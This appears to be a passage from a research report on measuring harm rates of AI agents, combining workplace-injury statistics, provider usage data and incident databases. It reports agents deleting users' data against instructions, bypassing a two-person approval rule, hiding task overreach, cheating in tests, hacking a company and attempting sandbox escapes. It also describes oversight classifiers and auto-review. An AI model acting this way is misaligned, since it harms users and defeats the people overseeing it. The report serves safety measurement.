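The two sources together contain 79,379 cases. The survey has 30,800 of them, so it missed 61%. *Capture–recapture* analysis estimates how many cases are missing from both sources. If two lists are independent, the share of the first list that also appears on the second shows how complete the second is. Including the estimated missing cases raises the share that the survey missed to 68%.

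The extra seven points are unreliable because they depend on how the cases missing from both lists are estimated. The simplest capture–recapture formula, applied to the totals, gives 17,115 × 48,579 / 13,685, or about 61,000 missing cases. Rosenman and colleagues got 15,654 by working separately through types of injury and workplaces. The 61% doesn't depend on that choice, but it does depend on the matching. This was difficult because most of the survey's records had no social security number, but the researchers counted doubtful matches as matches to avoid exaggerating the gap.

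Their main estimate is about 869,000 cases a year in Michigan, three times the official 282,000. This assumes that the survey missed minor cases at the same rate as the serious ones they could match by person. When they instead matched by company, and assumed that a company's cases in different databases were the same cases, the survey appeared to have caught 74% of the total. The true share for all cases is probably between the two results. The data are now about 25 years old.

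No single factor can correct the undercount in every industry. The survey counted an estimated 59% of the longer absences in wholesale trade, but only 10% in transportation, communications and electrical services. If those two industries reported the same rate of longer absences, the true rate would be almost six times as high in the second.

Employers' records also missed a larger share of serious injuries than of all injuries. Rosenman and colleagues cite a 1987 audit that found 25% of lost-workday injuries missing, against 10% of all cases, and a 1998 audit that found 22% to 33% missing, against 11%. Road records are more complete for severe crashes, probably because police attend the worst ones, whereas a workplace injury may be visible only to the employer. Severe agent harms will often resemble workplace injuries in this respect.

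For an injury to enter the statistics, the worker has to report it, a doctor may have to recognise that work caused it, and the employer has to log it. If all three steps were required and each happened 70% of the time, for illustration, the statistics would include about 34% of injuries. Rosenman and colleagues say that employers see financial and regulatory reasons not to report fully, and that employees have their own reasons not to report.

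The recordable rate, also called the total recordable incident rate (TRIR), adds to those reasons. Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, explain that clients use it to choose contractors, companies use it to judge managers, and it may affect insurance premiums. A manager whose bonus depends on the rate can improve it by preventing injuries or, usually more cheaply, by keeping them off the log. These incentives fit the gaps in Michigan, but the matching can't show how much of the undercount they caused.

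If customers start choosing agents by their published harm rates, vendors will also be tempted to underreport harm. Researchers could check for this by matching vendors' records against customers' insurance claims, as Rosenman and colleagues matched the workplace injury survey against workers' compensation claims. News-based AI incident databases would be a poor substitute for insurance claims because they have reporting biases too.

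### How much of a company's rate is chance

Even an honest company's rate for one year is weak evidence of how safe it is. Hallowell and colleagues treat recordable cases as a Poisson count. They calculate that a company with seven cases in 980,000 hours has a rate of 1.4 per 200,000 hours, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.95. A larger company with 24 cases in 6 million hours has a rate of 0.8, with an interval from 0.54 to 1.19. The smaller company's rate is nearly twice as high, but if both had the same true rate and 31 cases between them, the smaller one would still have seven or more about 13% of the time.

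A company with a measured injury rate of 1.00 would need about 300 million hours of data, or a year's work by 150,000 people, to establish that its true rate is between 0.95 and 1.05. Over those hours it would record about 1,540 cases. At an illustrative rate of 25 harms per million tasks, agents would have to complete more than 60 million tasks to reach the same precision.

Hallowell and colleagues also tested the rate on 15 years of monthly counts of recordable injuries, deaths and hours worked from ten construction organisations. They fitted statistical models to each organisation's history. The best model predicted the observed rate in only 2% to 4% of trials, so they call the rate "96-98% random". An organisation's past rate predicted its future rate reasonably well only with at least 100 months of data.

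This percentage measures how often predictions failed, not how much of the variation chance causes. If a company's true average is ten cases a month, the chance of exactly ten in any one month is 13%, so a forecaster who knew that average would still fail 87% of the time if the test required the exact number. The 100-month result also implies that companies differ in lasting ways, and that it takes years of data to see those differences.

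The paper also can't have as much data as it states. It reports 3.26 trillion hours worked at ten companies over 15 years, or about 217 billion a year. That would be most of the hours worked by all Americans, which the National Safety Council puts at about 298 billion for 2024. A total of 3.26 billion would be plausible, since it implies about 109,000 full-time workers.

Hallowell and colleagues conclude that the rate can help to compare industries over long periods, but that nobody should use it to compare companies. The second conclusion goes slightly too far, because even a small company's record adds something to a comparison when it is adjusted with the empirical Bayes correction used in road safety. But they are right about how most companies use the rate, which is to compare one month or year with the next without any correction.

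### Heinrich's triangle

Because serious injuries are rare at any one company, safety managers have long tracked minor ones instead. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, proposed in 1931 that for every major injury there are 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. People usually draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Heinrich held that all three levels share the same causes, so reducing accidents at the base should also reduce serious injuries.

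If the ratio were fixed, it would be similar in every industry. The last column below is the Bureau's recordable rate for 2024 divided by the National Safety Council's preventable death rate.

| Industry | Recordable cases per 100 full-time workers | Preventable deaths per 100,000 full-time workers | Cases per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail trade | 3.0 | 1.1 | 2,730 |
| Manufacturing | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1,350 |
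| Transportation and warehousing | 4.4 | 11.1 | 400 |
| Construction | 2.2 | 8.8 | 250 |
| Agriculture, forestry and fishing | 3.9 | 20.9 | 190 |
| Mining, including oil and gas | 1.2 | 13.7 | 90 |

Retail workers have 2.5 times as many recordable cases per hour as miners, yet miners are about 12 times as likely to die. The ratio of recordable cases to deaths varies 30-fold across the table. Some of that comes from differences in coverage, such as the survey's omission of small farms, and some from uneven reporting. But even reporting as uneven as Michigan's would account for only a sixfold difference. Similarly, loggers have the highest death rate of any listed occupation, yet the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *number and rate of nonfatal work injuries by industry subsector* gives forestry and logging 2.0 injuries per 100 full-time workers, half the rate for agriculture, forestry and fishing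 as a whole.

Minor injuries and deaths also tend to have different causes. In the Michigan data, half of the injuries in the Bureau's survey that led to longer absences were to muscles, tendons and similar tissue. Nationally, transportation incidents cause 38% of work deaths. An employer could therefore halve its back strains and greatly lower its recordable rate without making its drivers any safer.

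Hallowell and colleagues found no link between recordable rates and deaths in their construction data, and concluded that the rate is no guide to the risk of death. Their result is weaker evidence than the differences between industries. If the companies really worked 3.26 billion hours, and people died at the 2024 rate for construction, the data would contain only about 150 deaths over 1,800 company-months, so a moderate link could easily go unnoticed.

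The ratio of minor incidents to deaths could still be fairly stable within a single hazard. Luck may be the only difference between a roofer who slips and grabs the gutter and one who falls, so counting slips on roofs should help to predict deaths from falls, though counting cut fingers would not.

For agents, minor misbehaviour is the obvious base for an accident triangle, because testers can observe thousands of cases without anyone suffering a loss. Suppose that over a million tasks an agent makes 10,000 edits to files it should have left alone and attempts 100 unauthorised deletions. An update then halves the edits but doubles the attempted deletions. Total misbehaviour falls by nearly half, so a forecaster who applied a fixed ratio to the total would predict fewer serious incidents, even though the acts that could destroy a database have become twice as common.

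It would be better to count warning signs separately for each kind of serious harm, and to include only acts that would cause that harm if nothing stopped them. For the loss of live data, these would include blocked delete commands and attempts to use credentials that nobody gave the agent. The share of attempts that end in a loss would still depend on the deployment. It is roughly *a* × *u*, where *a* is the probability that permissions allow the harm and *u* is the probability that nobody stops it. For example, 1,000 attempted deletions would cause no losses in a sealed test copy, but 50 at a company where 10% of attempts can reach live data and half of those go unstopped.

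## What usage records show about agents' volume and autonomy

Most of what outsiders know about how much people use agents, and how freely those agents act, comes from what the companies holding the logs choose to publish. The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It analyzes a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public interface, through which thousands of customers run their own agents on its Claude models. This sample covers many kinds of agent but shows only one action at a time. The paper also uses data from Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, which show whole sessions of that one product.

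### Safeguards and risk scores in a million tool calls

Anthropic used Claude to classify each sampled call based on the call itself and the instructions and conversation before it. Claude classified 80% of calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person seemed to be involved in the work in 73% of calls. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

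The figure for human involvement is probably too high. When Anthropic's researchers checked Claude's classifications by hand, those reporting no human involvement were nearly always right, but some reported involvement where there was none. At least a quarter of the calls therefore had no human involvement. People took part in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on very complex ones, such as writing a compiler. The share of calls without a person was about 2.5 times as high on the very complex tasks, which usually take more steps. Multiplying average task length by average oversight would therefore underestimate harm in real use, as it did in the worked example of supervised and autonomous tasks.

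Although 0.8% is a small share, it amounts to 8,000 irreversible actions per million calls. Reversible actions can also be harmful. PocketOS had a 30-hour outage, even though Railway later recovered the data.

Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 means the action would have no consequences if it went wrong, and a 10 means it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score means the agent appeared to be following explicit instructions, and a high score means it appeared to be operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores in each group.

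| Group of similar tool calls | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Installing disguised back doors that steal access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

Most calls had low risk scores, while autonomy scores varied more. Few groups of calls scored high on both risk and autonomy. Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest groups, including attempts to steal data, were security tests.

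The risk score measures possible consequences, and nobody checked whether any of these actions hurt anyone. A group with a score of 6 may have caused no losses, and millions of meeting reminders may have caused thousands of small ones. These scores are only comparative, like Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj's score for agents at banks, so multiplying them by numbers of calls would not give an expected number of harms.

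### How experience changes approval and interruption

Anthropic measured how long each Claude Code turn lasted, from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or the user interrupted it. The median stayed close to 45 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled by mid-February and people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

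The earlier rise was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that both better models and users' growing trust and ambition contributed to it.

By default, Claude Code asked for approval before each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all its actions in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action before it happens, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong.

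Experience therefore changes both exposure and oversight. Experienced users' agents probably take more steps between checks, which raises *T* in the model of harm per task, but experience could raise or lower *u*, the probability that nobody stops an error. A user who is watching can stop an agent that spends ten minutes rewriting the wrong files, but not one that deletes a database in nine seconds. The interruption rate also doesn't measure how many errors people catch, because users interrupt for other reasons too. In about a third of interruptions, users were supplying missing context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users stopped the agent because they already had what they needed.

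Experience may explain only part of the difference between new and experienced users. The approval data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to skip approvals from the start.

The mix of new and experienced users also matters for forecasts. Suppose newcomers use full auto-approval in 20% of sessions and experienced users in 40%. If each group accounts for half of all sessions, the average is 30%. If rapid growth raises the newcomers' share to 80%, the average falls to 24%, even though each person is gradually approving less by hand. When growth slows and the newcomers' share shrinks, the average will rise again, even if neither group's rate changes. A forecaster who extrapolated from the period of rapid growth would therefore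 overestimate later supervision.

Agents also limit their own autonomy. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This suggests that people stepped in less at least partly because the agent needed less help, not just because they were paying less attention.

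### Limits of the February study

Anthropic cannot reliably link the calls that a customer's agent makes, so its sample of a million calls gives no rate per task. Sampling by call also gives more weight to agents that take many steps. If software tasks made up half of all calls and each took five times as many calls as other tasks, they would be only a sixth of all tasks.

Anthropic also cannot see what happens after a call. An agent that seems to act alone may be filling a queue that a person checks before anything goes out, in which case the study understates oversight. Claude also tends to see human involvement where there is none, which leads the study to overstate oversight, and nobody knows which error is larger. Some of the recorded actions are tests and simulations, which customers run through the same interface. Anthropic couldn't tell, for example, whether Claude's financial trades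 were executed. Simulated trades increase the measured exposure even though they can't lose anyone money.

The study covers one provider from late 2025 to early 2026. For privacy reasons, Anthropic's researchers could not read customers' data, so they relied on Claude's classifications and checked them against internal data where they could. Because the agents also run on Claude, Claude could miss the same problems they miss. To protect privacy, Anthropic also left out groups of actions that came from very few customers, which would exclude a rare and dangerous use.

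### Steps per session

Session records supply one of the missing figures, the number of steps agents take. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to about ten actions on average, though sometimes to more than 100. That is roughly 40 actions per session, close to the 38 tool calls per session in the data curators' workshop.

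Claude took about eight actions per turn when the user made over 80% of the decisions about how to do the work, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the decisions about what to do. Greater autonomy went with more actions between prompts, although the tasks may also have differed.

Users' knowledge of the subject made a similar difference. Prompts from novices led to about five actions each, and prompts from experts led to about 12. If every action were equally likely to cause harm, an expert's prompt would be more than twice as likely to do so as a novice's. But experts may also give clearer instructions and notice more mistakes. Their sessions ended in verified success about twice as often as novices' sessions, even after Anthropic adjusted for the type and value of the work.

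Over the seven months, the share of sessions in which people mainly fixed broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share in which they deployed, configured or ran software rose from 14% to 21%. The second kind of work is more likely to involve live systems, so the share of steps that could do harm probably rose too.

Coding sessions may be a poor guide to other work. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* covers 1.2 million sessions from May 2026 with Cowork, the company's agent for office tasks. The largest category was business processes and operations, and The Decoder reports that software development made up 8.7% of sessions. People can test code before they use it, but a wrong figure in a status report may go unnoticed, so *u* could be higher for office work even if the tasks are shorter.

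### Growth in users and task size

OpenAI has published more about growth. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses records from Codex, OpenAI's coding and office agent. Weekly users grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026. The tasks also became larger. In December 2025, 35% of individual users sent at least one request that a model estimated would take an experienced person an hour or more. In May 2026, 70% did. The share who sent at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% to 25.6% over the same period.

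A person who sends more requests has more chances to send a large one, so heavier use alone would raise these shares. The average task therefore didn't necessarily become 12 times longer. The estimates also come from a 0.1% sample of individual accounts whose owners let OpenAI train on their data. Still, the effects of more users and larger tasks multiply, so a forecast based on user numbers alone would probably have been too low for this period.

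Some users run agents for much longer than others. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee who used Codex had it working for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 hours of agent work a day, equivalent to three agents running around the clock. Outside OpenAI, about two thirds of users never ran two agents at once during the week of the study. OpenAI's staff have unlimited use and know the tools unusually well, so their usage is an example of heavy use rather than typical use.

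User numbers have risen further since then. Codex had more than 5 million weekly users in June, according to 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the technology outlet Every. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) reports that Codex and ChatGPT Work, a newer agent for multi-step tasks, had a combined 10 million users on 21 July. 机器之心 reports that the two had more than 40 million by October.

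That is a fourfold rise in three months, but the number of tasks may have grown much less. In July the Codex desktop app became the new ChatGPT app, so some of the new users may mainly chat and only occasionally give it a task. Even among Codex users in June, Johnston and colleagues found that only 60% of turns used a tool.

Public code repositories offer a check that doesn't depend on the providers. On GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimated that 15% to 19% of projects showed traces of coding agents in October 2025. *Agentic Much?* (2026) put the range at 22% to 29% by February 2026. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) found traces in 72% of projects begun after late August 2025, compared with 26% of older ones. Many of the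 new projects are themselves tools for AI agents, so 72% would be too high for new software in general. Traces also show that somebody used an agent but not how many tasks it did.

The session and running-time studies both leave out some automated use. Anthropic counted only interactive sessions and says that the non-interactive use it excluded is a substantial share of activity. Johnston and colleagues excluded batch runs, in which a script starts the agent, from their running times. The omitted runs are probably among those that people watch least. In the worked example, unsupervised tasks made up a fifth of the total but caused more than nine tenths of the harm, so the missing data could matter more to a harm forecast than all the recorded data.

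### Permissions in use

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives more direct figures on approvals than the company's February study. It reports that users approved 97% of the permission requests they saw, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the requests. About 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for terminal commands.

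Nearly half of active command-line users (49.5%) had written a rule that lets some terminal commands run without asking. Anthropic says that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as permissive. It doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule, so the share with practically unlimited commands could be between about 24% and 48%. Either way, that is far larger than the share who explicitly allowed every command.

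Users could review every request carefully and still approve 97% of them, if that share were harmless. Anthropic points out that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they were more critical when the question was about the work itself. Neither rate measures how many dangerous commands users approved.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which used interviews with software practitioners and a follow-up survey, found that how closely people watched an agent depended on the task's perceived risk, their trust in the agent, time and fatigue. An analyst therefore can't assume that supervision stays constant through a long working day.

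Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in "auto mode", in which a separate classifier checks each action and blocks the dangerous ones. The February figures on auto-approval therefore describe an older default. Under the new one, an agent that runs without asking for approval is still checked by the classifier. But all these sessions rely on the same classifier, which adds another source of shared failures.

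OpenAI built a similar reviewer for Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot, labeled illustrative, of its use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can edit certain folders but not reach the network. The reviewer checked the other 720 and denied seven. In four of those cases the agent found a safer way to continue, and in the other three it asked the user. Without the reviewer, users would have had to answer all 720 requests.

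OpenAI's rate of seven denials per 10,000 actions can't be read as a harm rate, because the reviewer may have blocked harmless actions and did not check actions inside the sandbox. Denial rates also depend on how strict the reviewer is. At the payroll company Gusto, which uses Claude Code's auto mode, about 10% of sessions include a block. If each session had 40 actions, OpenAI's rate would produce a block in only about 3% of sessions. Denial logs would be more useful if people reviewed a sample and recorded which actions would have caused a loss.

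The tools developers install are broader but less direct evidence of agents' permissions. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, classified 177,436 public tools for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Tools that change something, rather than only reading or analysing data, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a whole browser or computer, made up 14% of the tools but 45% of downloads.

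This suggests that agents can affect more than they used to, but download counts measure how often people install a tool, not how often it runs. Stein had download data for about a fifth of the servers that supply these tools, and warns that the data may mostly reflect developers' experiments. A tool's permissions also depend on the credentials it is given, which are not in the download data.

Developers rarely state an agent's permissions where outsiders can read them. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) found explicit permissions in only 31 of 6,145 agent configuration files in code repositories (0.5%), compared with 33% of files that control ordinary automated workflows. Many of the agents probably have limits in private settings instead, so the 0.5% is a better measure of what outsiders can learn than of what agents can do.

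### Terms of the model that usage data can fill

As an illustration, if 40 million people each ran five sessions a week with 40 actions per session, agents would take 8 billion actions a week. If 0.8% of those were irreversible, as in Anthropic's data, that would be 64 million irreversible actions a week. If one in a million of these caused a loss, there would be 64 losses a week, and if one in 10,000 did, there would be 6,400. Usage records can't narrow that range because none connects actions to losses.

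| Term | What usage data provide | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Weekly users of some products; traces in public code | Total tasks or tool calls for any provider, including non-interactive runs |
| Steps per task (*T*) | About 40 actions in a typical Claude Code session | Steps per delegated task; office work and unattended runs |
| Hazard per step (*h*) | Nothing | The whole term |
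| Share of steps whose permissions allow harm (*a*) | Approval rules, tool downloads, the share of calls that look irreversible | What each agent's credentials can reach |
| Probability that nobody stops an error (*u*) | Rates of human involvement, auto-approval, interruption and denial | The share of harmful errors that people or software stop in real use |
| Severity | Comparative risk scores | Actual losses |

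## What incident records show, alone and divided by use

Usage records count what agents do but don't show which actions caused harm. Incident records describe harm, often in detail, but leave out the uneventful tasks needed for the denominator of a harm rate.

### How the databases collect cases

Anyone can submit a report, usually a news story, to the AI Incident Database. Editors then decide whether it describes a new incident or one already listed. The database describes its early collection as "intentionally broad". Examples include a driverless car that killed a pedestrian, a trading algorithm that crashed a market, and a facial recognition system that led to an innocent person's arrest. The OECD monitor groups news reports about hazards as well as incidents, so its raw entries include events that hurt nobody.

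The AI Incident Database held 1,505 records on 17 June 2026 (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, 2026). Allmendinger and colleagues later combined it with the OECD monitor and the AIAAIC repository, merged duplicates, and discarded OECD reports in which no harm occurred or AI played no part. That left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. Of these, 6,129 appear only in the OECD monitor, so the other two collections together contain less than a third of the total.

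All three depend heavily on journalists, so they miss unreported incidents and over-represent large companies in the English-speaking world, as Allmendinger and colleagues note. Mengesha and colleagues add that news favours sudden, dramatic events over slow and diffuse ones. Small harms caused by agents will therefore rarely appear in the records.

Companies rarely report incidents themselves. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with companies' filings to the American securities regulator and found that the companies involved had reported only 33. The founders of the AI Incident Database hoped that companies and governments would share their own incident data, but according to the database, this has not happened as they hoped after eight years.

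Many entries also have little to do with ordinary use. An AI model that classifies the database's incidents for MIT's charts tagged about half of them as intentionally caused. The rate of harm from deepfake scams should be calculated per attempted scam, but nobody logs the attempts.

Dates are a less obvious problem. Where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both when a harm began and the date under which a database listed it, the listed date was later by a median of 117 days, and by more than 485 days in a quarter of cases. These delays can distort harm rates when use grows quickly. The reported number of people using OpenAI's two main agents quadrupled between July and October 2026, so dividing a July harm by October's use could make the rate look like a quarter of its actual value.

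The collections also lack many of each other's cases. Among 20 AIAAIC incidents and 16 from the AI Incident Database with "agent" in the title, Wang and colleagues found only six in both. The simplest capture–recapture formula, which researchers also apply to workplace injuries, gives an estimated total of 20 × 16 / 6, or about 53, while the two collections together contain 30. This estimate is very rough. It may be too low because both collections draw on the same news, or too high because their editors word titles differently. It also does not cover harms that had no chance of becoming news.

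### Incidents by level of autonomy

Someone has to code each incident for autonomy before these records can be used to study it. Allmendinger and colleagues included the OECD's four levels of action autonomy in their codebook. Their main coder, the AI model Claude Opus 5.5, read each database entry and its linked articles and had to support every label with a quotation. A smaller Claude model independently coded a 10% sample, and a person checked 100 incidents.

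Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement, is 0 when two coders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.92 between the main coder and the person, and 0.88 to 0.90 between the two models for the type of risk. But the paper gives no kappa for autonomy and doesn't break down incidents by autonomy level, because its subject is whether companies had warned investors about the risks. The codebook gives autonomy level its own field in the released data, so other researchers could count the incidents at each level.

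Such a count for the 1,901 incidents would still be a poor guide to agents, because the sample includes only incidents involving a company with securities filings both before and after the event. OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies, so their incidents are left out unless a listed company was also involved. OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. Five companies account for 76% of the sample. The selection also underrepresents deliberate misuse, which makes up 43% of the full 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901. The full set would be a better place to look for incidents involving agents.

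Wang and colleagues publish a breakdown by autonomy. They searched 3,754 records from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC by product name, tag and title, and read the source reports for 950 candidates. They kept 695 in which an AI agent had caused a failure or harm while interacting with people. They also checked a random sample of 280 records that the search had not selected and found 23 that belonged in the set. At that rate, the search missed about 228 incidents, or about a quarter of the true total.

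In 453 of the 695 incidents (65%), the agent had low autonomy, meaning that the user took part in each step. In the other 242 (35%), the agent had high autonomy, meaning that it led the work while the user delegated, approved or observed. Two people coded 139 incidents independently and agreed closely on autonomy (kappa = 0.95).

Wang and colleagues warn that their counts describe the public record, not how often failures occur, so the 65% doesn't mean that closely supervised agents cause most of the harm. They also define agents broadly enough to include systems that only write replies. The low-autonomy cases include ChatGPT inventing newspaper articles and a companion chatbot making unwanted sexual advances.

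The individual high-autonomy cases are more informative about agents. Anthropic's Claude Cowork deleted a folder with about 15 years of family photographs while tidying a desktop. Google's Antigravity agent deleted an entire drive partition while clearing one project's cache, and most of the data could not be recovered. An agent built on the OpenClaw software kept deleting a user's emails despite repeated commands to stop. Amazon's Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated permissions, bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

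As at PocketOS, these agents had access to far more than the job required, and nobody could stop them in time. In the model of harm per task, *a* (the share of steps whose permissions allow the harm) and *u* (the probability that nobody stops the error) were both high. The cases show which errors are worth counting in tests, but not how often agents make them.

### Catalogues of agent incidents

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its task and did something to hide it. METR excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, which makes the catalogue more relevant to normal use.

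The entries can't be used to calculate a rate because of how METR gathered them. Eighteen come from its own tests, where it found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating and listed only those it considered most interesting. Another 24 come from a search of public documents, from which METR took every individual incident described in enough detail. Of these, 21 come from the documents that Anthropic publishes about its new models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared the last two entries anonymously. Anthropic's documents therefore supply nearly half of the catalogue, which may reflect the company's openness as much as its models' behavior. Ranking developers by their number of entries would make those that publish the most look worse.

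Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026) is closer to a register of harms. The curators retrieve and quote a source for every record. They separately mark whether anyone suffered a real loss, so a researcher's demonstration that an agent could leak data doesn't count as a leak. They also record the agent's autonomy, what it could access, and whether a safeguard existed and worked.

These fields correspond closely to the components of the harm rate. They could show, for example, what share of recorded harms happened despite a safeguard, but not how often safeguards fail, because the registry has no entries for tasks that went well or for most errors that safeguards stopped. Enkrypt AI states that the registry provides no base rates for deployed agents and that its counts depend on who publishes.

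### From six reports to tens of thousands of episodes

Companies see many more incidents than reach the news. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports on "unexpected or concerning model behavior" from the previous six months. Misalignment here means that a model acts against what its developers or users intend. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) covered the reports for the news outlet Axios.

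Ten days later, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The two figures are compatible because the larger one, according to Mills's unnamed sources, covers any step by a leading model that outside evaluators would consider problematic, including failed attempts. Some of the tests were designed to make models misbehave. Most of the incidents had caused no known harm outside the companies.

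An incident count depends as much on the unit counted as on the threshold. In what OpenAI calls the "wiki incident", its agents wrote to outside websites. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on one German wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. These posts could be counted as one incident or as roughly 17,000 acts. Mills describes how hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which could be counted as one episode or as hundreds of misbehaving agents.

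| What counts as one | Count |
|---|---|
| A report of concerning behaviour that OpenAI published for a six-month period | 6 |
| An act against a user's intention that METR catalogued | 44 |
| A publicly documented failure involving an agent or chatbot | 695 |
| A post found on one wiki | About 17,000 |
| A problematic step under investigation, including failed attempts and tests | Tens of thousands |

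These counts cover different companies and periods, but different ways of counting a single set of events could produce a similar spread. Suppose a company has logged 40,000 problematic steps. Leaving out failed attempts reduces them to 10,000, and leaving out deliberate tests reduces them to 600. Grouping steps with the same cause leaves 30 incidents, and the company may decide that only six are worth publishing, which is fewer than one for every 6,000 steps logged.

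Even tens of thousands of episodes could be a small share of the total runs. Mills reports that companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. In one set of tests, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of runs, and a million runs at that rate would include 15,000 attempts. Those tests gave the model a task it couldn't complete without escaping, so 1.5% isn't an estimate for ordinary work. Dividing the reported episodes by the reported test runs wouldn't give a rate either, because some episodes happened in real use. No company appears to have published its total internal agent alerts alongside its total internal agent runs.

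### Separating harm from exposure

The crudest way to estimate a harm rate is to divide public incidents by public use. If 40 million people each run five agent sessions a week, as in the earlier illustration, they run about 10 billion a year. Even if all 242 high-autonomy incidents had happened in one year, the rate would be one recorded incident per 43 million sessions. The true rate would be one per 430,000 sessions if the databases contain one harm in 100, and one per 4,300 if they contain one in 10,000. Michigan's workplace injury survey missed roughly two thirds of longer absences, so its count of them needs to be multiplied by about three. Nobody knows the right multiplier for agents, even to the nearest factor of ten.

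Mengesha and colleagues therefore try to find out only whether a harm rate is rising or falling, which is easier. They begin with a *monitoring question* that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as a harm, and the time period. A question for agents might be "How many of the tasks that people give to a coding agent with write access to a live database destroy data each year?" With a question this specific, analysts know in advance whether to count a failed attempt or a test.

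The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods. The quality of the evidence falls into one of four tiers:

| Tier | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as crash filings |
| 2 | Several partial sources combined |
| 3 | A range judged plausible by experts |
| 4 | No estimate, because the experts cannot agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100 |

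The weaker of the two estimates determines the confidence in the result. If harm grows faster than exposure, the rate is rising. Combining the direction of the rate with the direction of exposure gives four trajectories:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm rate rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm rate falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

To allow for errors, the analyst gives each of the four estimates an *uncertainty factor*. An estimate of 1,000 with a factor of 2 has a 95% range from 500 to 2,000. A simulation then repeatedly draws values from these ranges and counts how often each trajectory appears. A draw counts as unclassifiable if either trend is within about 5% of flat.

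### The self-harm case

Mengesha and colleagues applied the method to chatbots and self-harm, the case where they found that total harm rose while the rate of harm fell. They looked only at American users, and their estimates are Tier 2 because nobody publishes a count of the conversations.

The exposure estimate starts from OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It applies this share to all American chatbot users, estimated at 34 million a week in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. By this estimate, exposure rose threefold between 2024 and 2025.

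The share of bad responses, estimated from OpenAI's tests of successive models, was 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Harmful conversations therefore rose by a factor of only 1.7, to 4 million, and the trajectory was classed as "mitigating".

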